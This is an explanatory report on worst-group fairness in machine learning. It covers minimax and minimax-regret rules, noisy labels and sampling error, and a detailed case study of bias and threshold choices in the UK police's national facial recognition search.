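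Irreducible error is the more likely explanation for Chen and colleagues' census results. A model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000 was wrong more often about men than about women, by 8.5 percentage points, give or take 6.9. By one estimate, the irreducible error was 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Men were the lowest-scoring group but not obviously the neglected one, because the model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Among managers and executives, it missed 41.2% of the women and 15.7% of the men. Chen and colleagues suggest that the available data may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories could help.

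The smallest group does not always have the lowest accuracy. One model that predicted deaths in intensive care from clinical notes had its lowest error rate for Hispanic patients, who were only 3.4% of the sample, while White patients were 70.8%.

To find out whether more data would help, a developer can train on larger and larger samples and fit a curve to each group's error:

$$\text{err}_a(n) = \alpha_a n^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a.$$

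The first term shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows. The constant $\delta_a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. In the census data, increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. Chen and colleagues projected that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about four points in missed high earners and about eight points in false positives. Closing those gaps would take a different model or new information.

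The curve cannot show how much of $\delta_a$ is irreducible and how much comes from a badly fitting model. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that separating the two would require the best possible classifier as a benchmark, which developers usually do not have. The methods Chen and colleagues used to estimate irreducible error gave very different results. For men, one gave an upper limit of 4% and another a lower limit of 10%. All of them gave a higher upper limit for men than for women, so a developer may be able to tell which group is harder to predict without knowing by how much.

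### What minimax does with a noisy group

Minimax fairness can impose large losses on other groups for the sake of one whose error is mostly irreducible. Take the earlier example of one cut-off for two groups, and make group B harder to predict. Group A still has 800 members, with scores that average 2 for positives and 0 for negatives. Group B has 200 members, but its positives now average 0.5 and its negatives −0.5, so their averages are only half as far apart as in A. Everything else stays the same. B's error is

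$$\text{err}_B(c) = \tfrac12\,[1-\Phi(c+0.5)] + \tfrac12\,\Phi(c-0.5),$$

which reaches its lowest value, 30.9%, at a cut-off of 0. A's lowest error is still 15.9%, at a cut-off of 1. A group's regret is its error minus the lowest error any available model could reach for that group:

| Rule | Cut-off | Error in A | Error in B | Regret in A (points) | Regret in B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
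| Lowest average error | 0.89 | 16.0% | 36.7% | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Lowest maximum regret | 0.54 | 18.3% | 33.3% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Lowest maximum error (minimax) | 0.00 | 26.1% | 30.9% | 10.3 | 0.0 |

(The regrets come from unrounded errors.)

Moving from the lowest average error to minimax removes about 12 errors in B and adds 81 in A. In the original example, minimax stopped when the two groups' errors were equal. Here they are still unequal when B reaches its minimum, so the rule keeps lowering the cut-off as long as B gains anything. The last step, from 0.1 to 0, adds about 14 errors in A and removes less than a fifth of an error in B.

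### Minimax regret

The middle row of the table follows a rule that Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed for cases like this. Minimax regret chooses the model whose highest group regret is as low as possible:

$$\min_h \max_k \Big[\text{err}_k(h) - \min_{h'} \text{err}_k(h')\Big].$$

Because the rule subtracts each group's own minimum error, a group does not get priority merely for being hard to predict. In the example, B makes about seven fewer errors than when average error is minimized, and A makes about 18 more.

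Agarwal and Zhang show the difference with a tiny example. In one group a quantity is always 0.1. In the other it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must make the same guess for everyone, either 0.3 or 0.6, and pays the squared error:

| Guess | Loss, steady group | Loss, random group | Highest loss | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

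Minimax loss gives a guess of 0.6, which lowers the random group's loss by 0.03 and raises the steady group's by 0.21. But 0.25 of the random group's loss is due to chance, and no guess could remove it. Minimax regret gives a guess of 0.3.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example where their own rule arguably makes the worse choice. With round numbers, suppose three models have these errors:

| Model | Error, group 1 | Error, group 2 | Highest error | Highest regret |
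|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60 points |
| Y | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50 points |
| Z | 51% | 40% | 51% | 51 points |

Minimax regret chooses Y over Z, which raises group 2's error from 40% to 90% to lower group 1's by one percentage point. This happens because model X, which nobody would use, sets a standard of zero error for group 1 that no reasonable model can approach. Using regret removes the extra influence of noisy groups, but like worst-group accuracy, it doesn't limit how much one group can lose for another's gain.

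The rule also depends on what counts as the lowest achievable error. Agarwal and Zhang use the error of the best model of the type the developer has chosen. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) instead subtracts the group's irreducible error. For instance, if every available model is a straight line and one group's data follow a curve, that group's regret can be zero by the first standard even though a better type of model would help it a great deal. The second standard would count the missed improvement, but irreducible error is hard to estimate. Both standards are hard to apply to small groups, because a flexible model can memorise 50 people and appear to reach zero error, which makes the group's regret look larger than it is.

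### Poor inputs and biased labels

Subtracting irreducible error assumes that nobody is responsible for it, but a group's outcomes may be hard to predict because someone collected poor information about its members. In the noisy example, the developer gives each person in B one weak test. If the developer instead averaged four such tests per person, with independent errors, B's error at its own cut-off would fall from 30.9% to 15.9%, the same as A's minimum. The higher error was irreducible only because the developer tested each person once. B's regret is zero at a cut-off of 0, so a developer judged on regret would have no reason to pay for more tests, while one judged on B's raw error of 30.9% would.

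Some X-rays are worse inputs than others for judging heart size. Radiologists prefer images in which the beam passes from back to front, because the opposite direction magnifies the heart. Bissoto and colleagues' model detected 59% of enlarged hearts in back-to-front images and 46% in front-to-back ones. If a hospital used the front-to-back view more often for some patients, the model's lower score for them would reflect a decision about their care, and subtracting the extra error would hide that decision.

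Regret therefore helps a developer choose among models when the data are fixed, while raw error is a better guide to where new measurements might be worth paying for. Chen and colleagues argue that developers can achieve fairness by investing in data instead of sacrificing accuracy, especially where the stakes are high.

Errors in the labels are harder to deal with, because both scores assume that the labels are right. Chen and colleagues put historical bias in labels outside the scope of their work, and Martinez and colleagues assume that discrimination has not affected the labels. Suppose instead that a share $r$ of a group's yes/no labels are wrong at random. A model with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

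$$a(1-r) + (1-a)r.$$

If a model is right 95% of the time but 10% of the labels are wrong, it scores 86%. Minimax training may then impose losses on other groups to fix errors in the records rather than in the model. Measuring regret helps, because random label mistakes also raise the lowest error any model can reach.

Labels that are wrong in one direction can make a neglected group look well served. Suppose 40 of 100 people in a group are ill, but doctors have diagnosed only 20 of them. If the diagnoses are used as labels, a model that reproduces them scores 100% but misses half of the people who are ill, while a model that identifies exactly the 40 who are ill scores 80%. The model that repeats the doctors' mistakes therefore does better on both worst-group accuracy and regret. Developers can discover the problem only with outside evidence, such as a second diagnosis or a later test result.

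### Sampling error in the lowest score

Even if a model serves every group equally well, some group will come last in a test. Suppose ten groups of 50 cases each have a true accuracy of 90%. Chance makes each group's measured accuracy vary around 90% with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{50}} \approx 4.24 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Treat the scores as draws from a normal distribution. The lowest of $K$ draws is on average $d_K$ standard deviations below the mean, where

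$$d_K = -K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\varphi(z)\,[1-\Phi(z)]^{K-1}\,dz$$

and $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The expression in square brackets is the probability that another group scores above $z$, and all $K-1$ of the others must do so for a score of $z$ to be the lowest. For ten groups $d_K$ is 1.54, so the expected worst-group accuracy is $90 - 1.54 \times 4.24$, or about 83.5%. An exact calculation, which allows for the fact that a group can only have a whole number of errors, gives 83.1%.

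The expected figure falls with more groups and rises with larger ones. These values use the normal approximation, and true accuracy is 90% for every group:

| Number of groups | 50 cases each | 200 cases each | 1,000 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.6% | 88.8% | 89.5% |
| 10 | 83.5% | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| 100 | 79.4% | 84.7% | 87.6% |

Halving the shortfall takes four times as many cases per group. Dividing the same test set into more groups increases the shortfall, both because each group is smaller and because there are more of them. With the same model and predictions on 5,000 cases, the expected lowest score is 87.9% for ten groups of 500 and 79.4% for 100 groups of 50.

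Chance can also lead the developer to identify the wrong group as worst off. Suppose one of the ten groups has a true accuracy of 85% and the other nine have 90%. With 50 cases in each group, at least one other group will score lower than the 85% group in about 55% of tests. With 500 cases in each, the 85% group will score lowest in more than 90% of tests.

The same problem affects measures of the gap between groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such measures, including the difference between the highest and lowest scores, and found that all of them overstate the true gap on average. For the variance of the group scores they could calculate the excess exactly:

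$$\text{expected measured variance} = \text{true variance} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2,$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the standard error of group $k$'s score. If 100 groups of 50 all have a true accuracy of 80%, the true variance is zero, but chance alone makes the measured scores spread out with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. A developer might then accept real losses of accuracy to close a gap that does not exist.

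Lum and colleagues correct the variance by subtracting an estimate of the excess. Estimating the uncertainty is harder, because the usual method, bootstrapping, draws repeated samples from the test data and recalculates the measure each time. This resampling adds chance variation to what is already in the data, which inflates the results again. In their simulations with equal true performance, nominal 95% intervals from ordinary bootstrapping never contained the true variance, while intervals corrected for both sources of variation contained it over 99% of the time. On census data, the ordinary intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates between racial groups and between age groups, but the corrected intervals included zero.

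Their correction works for the variance, but there is no equally simple one for the minimum. A developer can instead use half of the test cases to find the lowest-scoring group and the other half to measure its accuracy. The luck that put the group last does not affect the second measurement, but each half has fewer cases.

Reporting a range for every group also helps. If a model is right about 42 of 50 cases, a standard 95% interval runs from about 71% to 92%, so its true accuracy could still be 90%. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox calculates such intervals and uses stricter significance tests when a developer compares many groups. Very small groups remain difficult. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) found that bootstrapping typically fails in the same conditions as the standard formula, giving intervals that are too narrow and in the wrong place. In *A statistical framework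 for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a clinical study, only 57 of 156 patient groups were large enough for adequate statistical power.

### Results with up to 144 groups

*Stylized Meta-Album* tested how the number of groups affects training methods. The researchers redrew photographs of plants, birds, dogs, aircraft and other subjects in various visual styles, and counted each subject in each style as a group. Four subjects in four styles make 16 groups, and 12 in 12 make 144. In training, each subject appeared mostly in one style, much as waterbirds appear mostly over water in Waterbirds, but the test sets were balanced. These are not groups of people, but the design let the researchers vary the number of groups.

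Researchers compared ordinary training with six other methods on eight datasets. With 144 groups, no method that worked without group labels did significantly better than ordinary training on any dataset. The researchers suggest that a model is less likely to rely on style when it sees each subject in many styles. On the aircraft and texture datasets, worst-group accuracy fell close to zero as the number of groups grew, although average accuracy stayed relatively high. When almost all versions of a model score near zero, a developer cannot use the score to choose between them.

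The researchers therefore proposed choosing a model's settings by its average accuracy on the three worst groups. They tested this on models trained by subsampling. The figures below are for 64 groups, and every cell gives the final model's accuracy on the *single* worst group:

| Images | Settings chosen by average accuracy | By worst-group accuracy | By the three worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
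| Aircraft | 19.8% | 21.5% | 22.7% |
| Birds | 85.3% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| Dogs | 31.2% | 34.9% | 34.3% |
| Plants | 64.3% | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Aerial photographs | 56.9% | 55.5% | 59.1% |
| Textures | 5.4% | 4.3% | 6.6% |

Choosing by the three worst groups gave higher worst-group accuracy than choosing by the single worst on five of the six datasets. The average gain was about four points, mostly from birds and plants, and the difference for aircraft could easily be due to chance. With 16 groups, choosing by the three worst was better on only three of the six datasets.

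The first column is more surprising because, on four datasets, choosing by average accuracy produced better worst-group accuracy than choosing by worst-group accuracy itself. Yang and colleagues had found that choosing by average accuracy could lower worst-group accuracy by many points. Which rule works better may depend on the number of groups and how noisy their scores are.

Averaging the three lowest scores reduces the effect of chance but does not remove it. In the example of ten equally well-served groups of 50, the three lowest scores average about 85.5%, still below the true 90%. This average varies from one test to the next with a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.5 for the single lowest score. But an average can hide one very badly served group, since scores of 40%, 80% and 81% have the same mean as scores of 66%, 67% and 68%.

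An appendix to *Stylized Meta-Album* estimates how far the lowest score should fall as the number of groups grows. It gives the drop as $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ standard deviations for $K$ groups, which is a close approximation only when $K$ is very large. For ten groups, the formula gives 2.15 standard deviations, but the correct figure is 1.54.

### Splitting, merging and overlapping groups

The way an evaluator divides people into groups can change which group is the worst. Suppose a hypothetical model has these accuracies, with 100 people in each combination of sex and age:

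| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| 50 and over | 74% | 82% | 78% |
| All ages | 82% | 81% | 81.5% |

An evaluator who compares the sexes will find that men are the worst-served group. One who compares ages will find that it is people aged 50 and over, and one who compares all four combinations of sex and age will find that it is older women. If the developer knows only people's sex, minimax training will begin by giving more weight to men, although the model serves older women worst.

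Groups can also overlap. If a developer uses the minimax method of Diana and colleagues to protect women, men, younger people and older people at once, everyone belongs to two groups, and each person's weight in training is the sum of the contributions from both. An older woman gets more weight if either women or older people have a high error.

Protecting overlapping groups does not protect every combination of them. If a model is 95% accurate for younger women and older men but 65% accurate for older women and younger men, and the four combinations are equally large, then women, men, younger people and older people all score 80%. Those four scores don't show that half of the people get much less accurate predictions. Treating each combination as a separate group solves the problem, but with several attributes, many combinations will be too small for their accuracy to be measured reliably.

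### Missing or wrong group labels

Evaluators often don't know who belongs to which group. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity, fewer than 1% with socioeconomic information, and fewer than 19% with results by age.

Partial records can also distort a group's score. Suppose a group has 100 members, and 60 state their ethnicity on a form. If the model is right about 48 of those 60 and 22 of the other 40, its true accuracy for the group is 70%, but an evaluator who uses only the completed forms will report 80%.

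Wrong group labels tend to make groups look more alike. Suppose a model is right for 95% of a group of 900 and 70% of a group of 100, and one person in ten in each group has the other group's label. The people labelled as the small group then include 90 of its real members and 90 from the large group. If the mislabelled people are typical of their real groups, the small group's measured accuracy is 82.5%. The worst-group score has risen by 12.5 points with no change in anyone's predictions. The large group's score barely moves, because it gains only ten people from the small one.

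Some researchers look for badly served groups without relying on recorded attributes. Bissoto and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort their X-rays into 15 groups of similar images. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across these clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across the recorded groups. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) had also found clusters with accuracy below 60% that recorded attributes did not reveal.

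The lowest-scoring cluster in the 2026 study is hard to interpret. The model labelled almost every image in it positive, so it detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly classified only 2% of the normal ones. But the algorithm used the model's predictions to form the clusters, so it would tend to group images that the model labelled positive. Recorded attributes, such as the direction of the X-ray or the presence of a pacemaker, explained some of the other clusters but not all. Detection rates differed by 24 percentage points between two clusters with similar descriptions.

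*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) offers a method whose groups are easier to describe. The method repeatedly splits patients by characteristics such as age, sex and blood pressure to separate good performance from bad. Any such search makes the problem of chance worse, because some of the thousands of possible groups will score badly by luck. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test after looking at the results. A developer who finds a low-scoring group this way needs to confirm the result on new cases before accepting losses for other groups to help it.

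## Which errors count, and who bears them: the UK police face search

When police search for a face, a false positive can make an innocent person a suspect, while a missed match can leave a crime unsolved. Even a precise accuracy figure counts these errors equally, although they affect different people. Alsayed (2026) therefore argues in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* that evaluators of police facial recognition should measure the two errors separately for each group.

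The face search in the UK's Police National Database shows how much it matters which errors count and who bears them. An official laboratory published rates for both kinds of error for six groups at five settings. Police chiefs, who had seen earlier results, had already changed the setting to reduce bias and then changed it back.

### How a search works

The database holds about 19 million police photographs of people detained at a police station. Police forces and other agencies run around 25,000 face searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). An officer submits a "probe" image of someone the police want to identify, typically a still from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The software, version 5.5 of Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID, scores the photographs in the database for similarity to the probe and returns a list of the best matches.

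One setting limits the length of the list. Another, the match threshold, is the lowest score a photograph can have and still appear. Without a threshold, the software returns a full list of strangers when the person is not in the database. Setting a threshold allows it to return an empty list instead. A higher threshold excludes more strangers, but it also excludes the right person more often, because two photographs of the same face can look different.

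A trained operator then compares the candidates with the probe by eye. If the operator accepts a match, an investigating officer reviews it and should look for other evidence before acting. Under police rules, a match is intelligence, not evidence.

### The laboratory test

The test results appear in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office commissioned. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a reference set of about 180,000 custody photographs with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. It ran 3,513 searches for people with a photograph in the set and 3,914 for people without one.

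With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so it ranks faces almost perfectly for every group, at least with good photographs. Large differences between groups appear only with a threshold. In the table, the true positive rate is the share of searches for people in the set that returned the right person among the top two candidates. The false positive rate is the share of searches for people *not* in the set that returned at least one stranger.

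| Person in the probe image | True positive rate at 0.80 | at 0.85 | at 0.90 | False positive rate at 0.80 | at 0.85 | at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 99.4% | 98.0% | 90.1% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 98.9% | 95.3% | 83.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White women | 98.6% | 96.8% | 92.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
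| White men | 98.8% | 97.0% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Everyone | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women returned a stranger about 100 times as often as searches for white women. The exact ratio is very uncertain, because the rate for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points and could be anywhere from about 5% to 15%, while the rate for white women is only about one search in 800. But chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between white people and the other two ethnic groups, or between Black women and Black men. The false positive rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

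At a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory found the differences in false positives too small to be statistically significant. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the true positive rates had diverged, to 97.9% for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. Those differences were statistically significant, while the difference between Black men and Black women fell just short of significance.

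As the threshold rises, the ratio of Black women's false positive rate to white women's grows, even though both rates fall. Black women's rate was about five times white women's at a threshold of 0.7 (71.6% against 14.9%) and 12 times at 0.75 (38.5% against 3.2%). Parity in false positives is no better as a guide, because very different settings achieve it. The rate is zero for every group at 0.9, and close to 100% for every group with no threshold, since nearly every search for an absent person then returns strangers.

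### The worst-served group depends on the error

At a threshold of 0.8, Black women have the highest false positive rate of any group. Their true positive rate is among the highest, at 99.4%, and white women have the lowest, at 98.6%, though all the groups fall within one point of each other. At a threshold of 0.9, Black men have by far the lowest true positive rate, 16 points below that of Asian men.

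Combining the two rates into one accuracy figure doesn't settle which group is worst served. If a share $m$ of searches are for people who are in the database, accuracy for group $k$ is

$$\text{acc}_k = m\,\text{TPR}_k + (1-m)(1-\text{FPR}_k),$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Here is the worst-group accuracy that the laboratory's figures imply for three values of $m$, assuming that $m$ is the same for every group:

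| Share of searches for people in the database | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.6% (Black women) | 98.8% (Black women) | 99.2% (Black men) |
| 50% | 94.8% (Black women) | 97.7% (Black men) | 91.5% (Black men) |
| 90% | 98.5% (Black women) | 95.8% (Black men) | 84.7% (Black men) |

Someone choosing among these three thresholds by worst-group accuracy would pick 0.9 in the first row, 0.85 in the second and 0.8 in the third. The rows differ only in the mix of searches, not in the software or its error rates. Police can't easily find out this mix, because when a search returns nothing they usually don't know whether the person was in the database.

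### Who loses at each setting

The laboratory reports its main results by the group of the person in the probe image, whom a false match does not directly affect. The person at risk is the stranger on the list, whose photograph is in the database because police once detained them. Most strangers on a list belong to the same group as the person in the probe image, so a high false positive rate in searches for Black women is mainly a risk to other Black women.

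How many people in each group end up on a list also depends on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory estimated this by weighting its searches to match arrests in England and Wales from 2020 to 2022. At a threshold of 0.7, about 13% of searches for people not in the set would then return a stranger. These are the groups of the strangers at the top of the list, next to each group's share of those arrests:

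| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 4% |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 27% |
| Black women | 1.0% | 9% |
| Black men | 8.6% | 16% |
| White women | 13.3% | 14% |
| White men | 69.2% | 29% |

White men are now the largest group of wrongly listed people, even though they have the lowest false positive rate, because police arrest so many of them. Black women make up 9% of those wrongly listed, about nine times their share of arrests. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the probe images can affect the outcome more than bias in the algorithm does. Its reference set had equal numbers from each group, so these shares would be different for the real database.

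It is less clear who loses from a missed match. If a burglar's photograph is in the database and the search fails to return it, the burglar benefits and the victim loses. At 0.9, the software missed 17% of Black men and 1% of Asian men. If a correct match is treated as a service, Black men are served worst, but guilty men benefit from being missed. The gap could equally count as unfair to Asian men, whom police would catch more often for the same crime.

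A missed match can harm the person the software fails to identify, since police use the search to identify missing people and the dead as well as suspects. It can also harm an innocent suspect whom the right match would have cleared. And if members of a group are often victims of crimes by other members, they are also harmed when the software fails to find the offender. A true positive rate doesn't distinguish these harms, because it counts every missed match the same, whether the person is a murderer, a shoplifter or a missing child.

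The police lose from both errors, through time spent on false leads and through crimes they fail to solve.

To compare thresholds, someone has to decide how bad one error is relative to the other. Suppose 500 of 1,000 searches are for people in the database and 500 are not. With the laboratory's overall rates, the totals are:

| Threshold | Missed matches | Searches that list a stranger |
|---|---|---|
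| 0.80 | 5 | 13.5 |
| 0.85 | 13 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 40.5 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 adds eight missed matches and prevents 12.5 false listings, which is worthwhile unless a missed match is more than about one and a half times as bad as a false listing. Raising it again to 0.9 adds 27.5 missed matches and prevents one false listing, which makes sense only if a false listing is more than 27 times as bad as a missed match. On these figures 0.85 looks like a sensible compromise, but someone who thinks careful officers will discard nearly all the false matches could reasonably prefer 0.8.

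Different thresholds for different groups would ease the conflict, as separate cut-offs did in the earlier example. A threshold of 0.85 for Black women would give a false positive rate of 1.2% and a true positive rate of 98.0%, while a threshold of 0.75 for white men would give rates of 1.6% and 99.3%. But an officer would have to judge sex and ethnicity from an image that may be blurred, and the law may not allow police to treat people differently on that basis.

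### The higher threshold and its reversal

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, over a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports, from internal documents, that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher threshold for matches. According to the documents, this greatly reduced the effect of the bias across race, age and sex, but it also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting too few leads, and the council reversed its decision a month after making it.

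At 25,000 searches a month, that fall would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with a possible match. The forces' complaint is hard to assess because a possible match is not necessarily a correct one. The percentages leave precision unknown, and precision can move in the opposite direction from worst-group accuracy, as it did on some datasets in SubpopBench. Two invented cases fit the same percentages:

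| Out of 100 searches | Probe images as good as the laboratory's | Many poor probe images |
|---|---|---|
| Person is in the database | 15 | 50 |
| Lower threshold: right person listed | 15 | 50 |
| Lower threshold: only strangers listed | 41 | 6 |
| Higher threshold: right person listed | 14 | 14 |
| Higher threshold: only strangers listed | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, the higher threshold makes the police lose one real lead and 41 false ones, so the complaint is mostly about losing bad leads. In the second, they lose 36 real leads and six false ones, and the victims of those 36 crimes have good reason to object. The council could have told these cases apart by comparing how many searches led to a confirmed identification before and after the change.

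The laboratory test isn't enough to decide between them. Its photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and most showed the face from the front. Real images, including those in the databases, are often much worse. In Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*, Scotland's biometrics commissioner warns that many of the custody photographs in national databases are too poor for effective matching. Poor images can lower the scores of true matches, so a high threshold may lose far more real leads than it did in the laboratory. But the national database is about 100 times the size of the test set, which gives every search more chances to find a stranger with a high score, so the false positive rate at a given threshold could also be higher in practice.

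### The argument over manual checks

The Home Office published the test results in December 2025. It acknowledged that the software was more likely to wrongly list people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". Its main defence was that an operator and an investigating officer check every possible match, and that no decision is based on the software's results alone. In effect, it argued that a false listing does little harm, which would favour a low threshold. The laboratory measured only the software, so it did not test this claim.

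The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office did say that, at the operational setting, the software found the right person in over 99% of test searches for people who were in the set. The laboratory's overall success rate in these searches was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.8 and 97.4% at 0.85, which suggests that police were using about 0.8 or lower. In that range, at least 9.9% of the test searches for Black women who were not in the set returned the wrong person.

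Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He added that false matches also waste police time. The police documents recorded no wrongful arrests from searches of the database by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. Such an encounter can be unpleasant even without an arrest. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist whom the Metropolitan Police's live street cameras misidentified, says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. (Live recognition is a separate system that compares passers-by with a watchlist.)

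Other officials objected to the secrecy. The ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked for "urgent clarity". Ministers had known since October 2024, according to a written parliamentary answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The APCC (2025), the association of the commissioners who oversee police forces, said it knew of no harm to any individual, but that this was more by luck than design.

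The regulator returned to the subject in August 2026 and found that police complied less well with data protection rules in retrospective searches than in live ones (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

### The replacement software

A better algorithm could reduce both kinds of error, and better versions of this one already existed. The police were using software from 2020, and Cognitec had since reached version 5.9. Cognitec says in Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that its upgrades improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias. US government tests support at least part of that claim. The false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9% with a 2018 version to 0.5% with one from 2024.

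After an open competition, the Home Office chose an algorithm from a different supplier, IDEMIA, for a new national facial matching service. It says the National Physical Laboratory tested that algorithm too. In December 2025 the plan was to start operational tests early in 2026. It is unclear whether the new software has since replaced Cognitec's in everyday searches.

A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". In its own summary, the department claims only that police can use it at settings where performance does not vary significantly between groups. The old algorithm also had a setting, 0.85, with no significant differences in false positives, and police chiefs had rejected a higher threshold because it produced too few leads. The new software still needs to find enough of the right people at its fair settings. A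 test of a few hundred people can also miss a real difference between groups. At 0.85, the old software's false positive rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Newer algorithms can still have much higher false positive rates for some groups than for others. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, cites research covered by the Federation of American Scientists on the system that performed best as of March 2025. That system's false positives were 358 times as common among West African women over 65 as among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. A very accurate system can have a large ratio between two tiny rates, so the ratio alone does not show how often either group was affected.

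### What the police inspectorate found in 2026

When the Home Office published the test, it also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use these searches. The inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to its figures, as quoted by CaraComp, police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. If those searches are comparable with the ones in the 2024 documents, that rate is far above the 14% police had complained about, and also above the original 56%.

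The inspectors' other findings weaken the Home Office's defence. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. Some acted on possible matches without enough further inquiry. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took "inappropriate investigative action". Users also submitted blurred images and images with several faces. Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which left the people in them at risk of a false match.

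The inspectors said that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, two years after police chiefs first heard of the problem. They also found no comprehensive law governing the technology. A week earlier, in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government had promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog.

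The government had asked the inspectorate to look at whether the bias had affected anyone. The findings show that some false or unchecked matches got past the manual checks, so a false listing can cause harm. But the findings, as Bot Mutiny reports them, don't include the number of people affected or a breakdown by ethnic group. Without those figures, nobody can say how much harm a higher threshold would have prevented, or for whom.

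## Moral arguments for and against putting the worst-off group first

Full figures from the police would still have left a moral question: how much may other groups lose so that the worst-served group can gain? Philosophers have debated a general version of it since the 1970s, mostly with income, health and education in mind. The four hypothetical models from the first section are a hard test for their arguments:

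| Model | Largest group (600) | Middle group (300) | Smallest group (100) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 90% | 70% | 90 |
| Q | 93% | 88% | 76% | 102 |
| R | 84% | 80% | 77% | 179 |
| S | 76% | 76% | 76% | 240 |

Choosing R over Q prevents one error in the smallest group but adds 78 in the other groups. Choosing Q over P is easier to defend because it prevents six errors in the smallest group and adds 18 in the others.

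### Rawls's difference principle

Researchers who want a philosophical basis for minimax fairness often turn to Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971). Under its "difference principle", social and economic inequalities are just only if they bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged. The principle ranks below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. Rawls did not apply it to prediction errors, but a developer who did so would choose R over Q, because Q's higher scores for the larger groups would count as unjust if lowering them would raise the smallest group's score.

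Rawls argues for the principle by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own class, talents or aims in life. Behind this "veil of ignorance", nobody can tailor the rules to their own advantage. People might then follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Rawls says that maximin is generally a poor guide to decisions under uncertainty, and that three features of a situation make it reasonable:

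- The chooser has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

He thinks the choice of a society's basic principles has all three to a high degree. Under some other principles, for instance, people might lose their liberty so that everyone else could benefit more.

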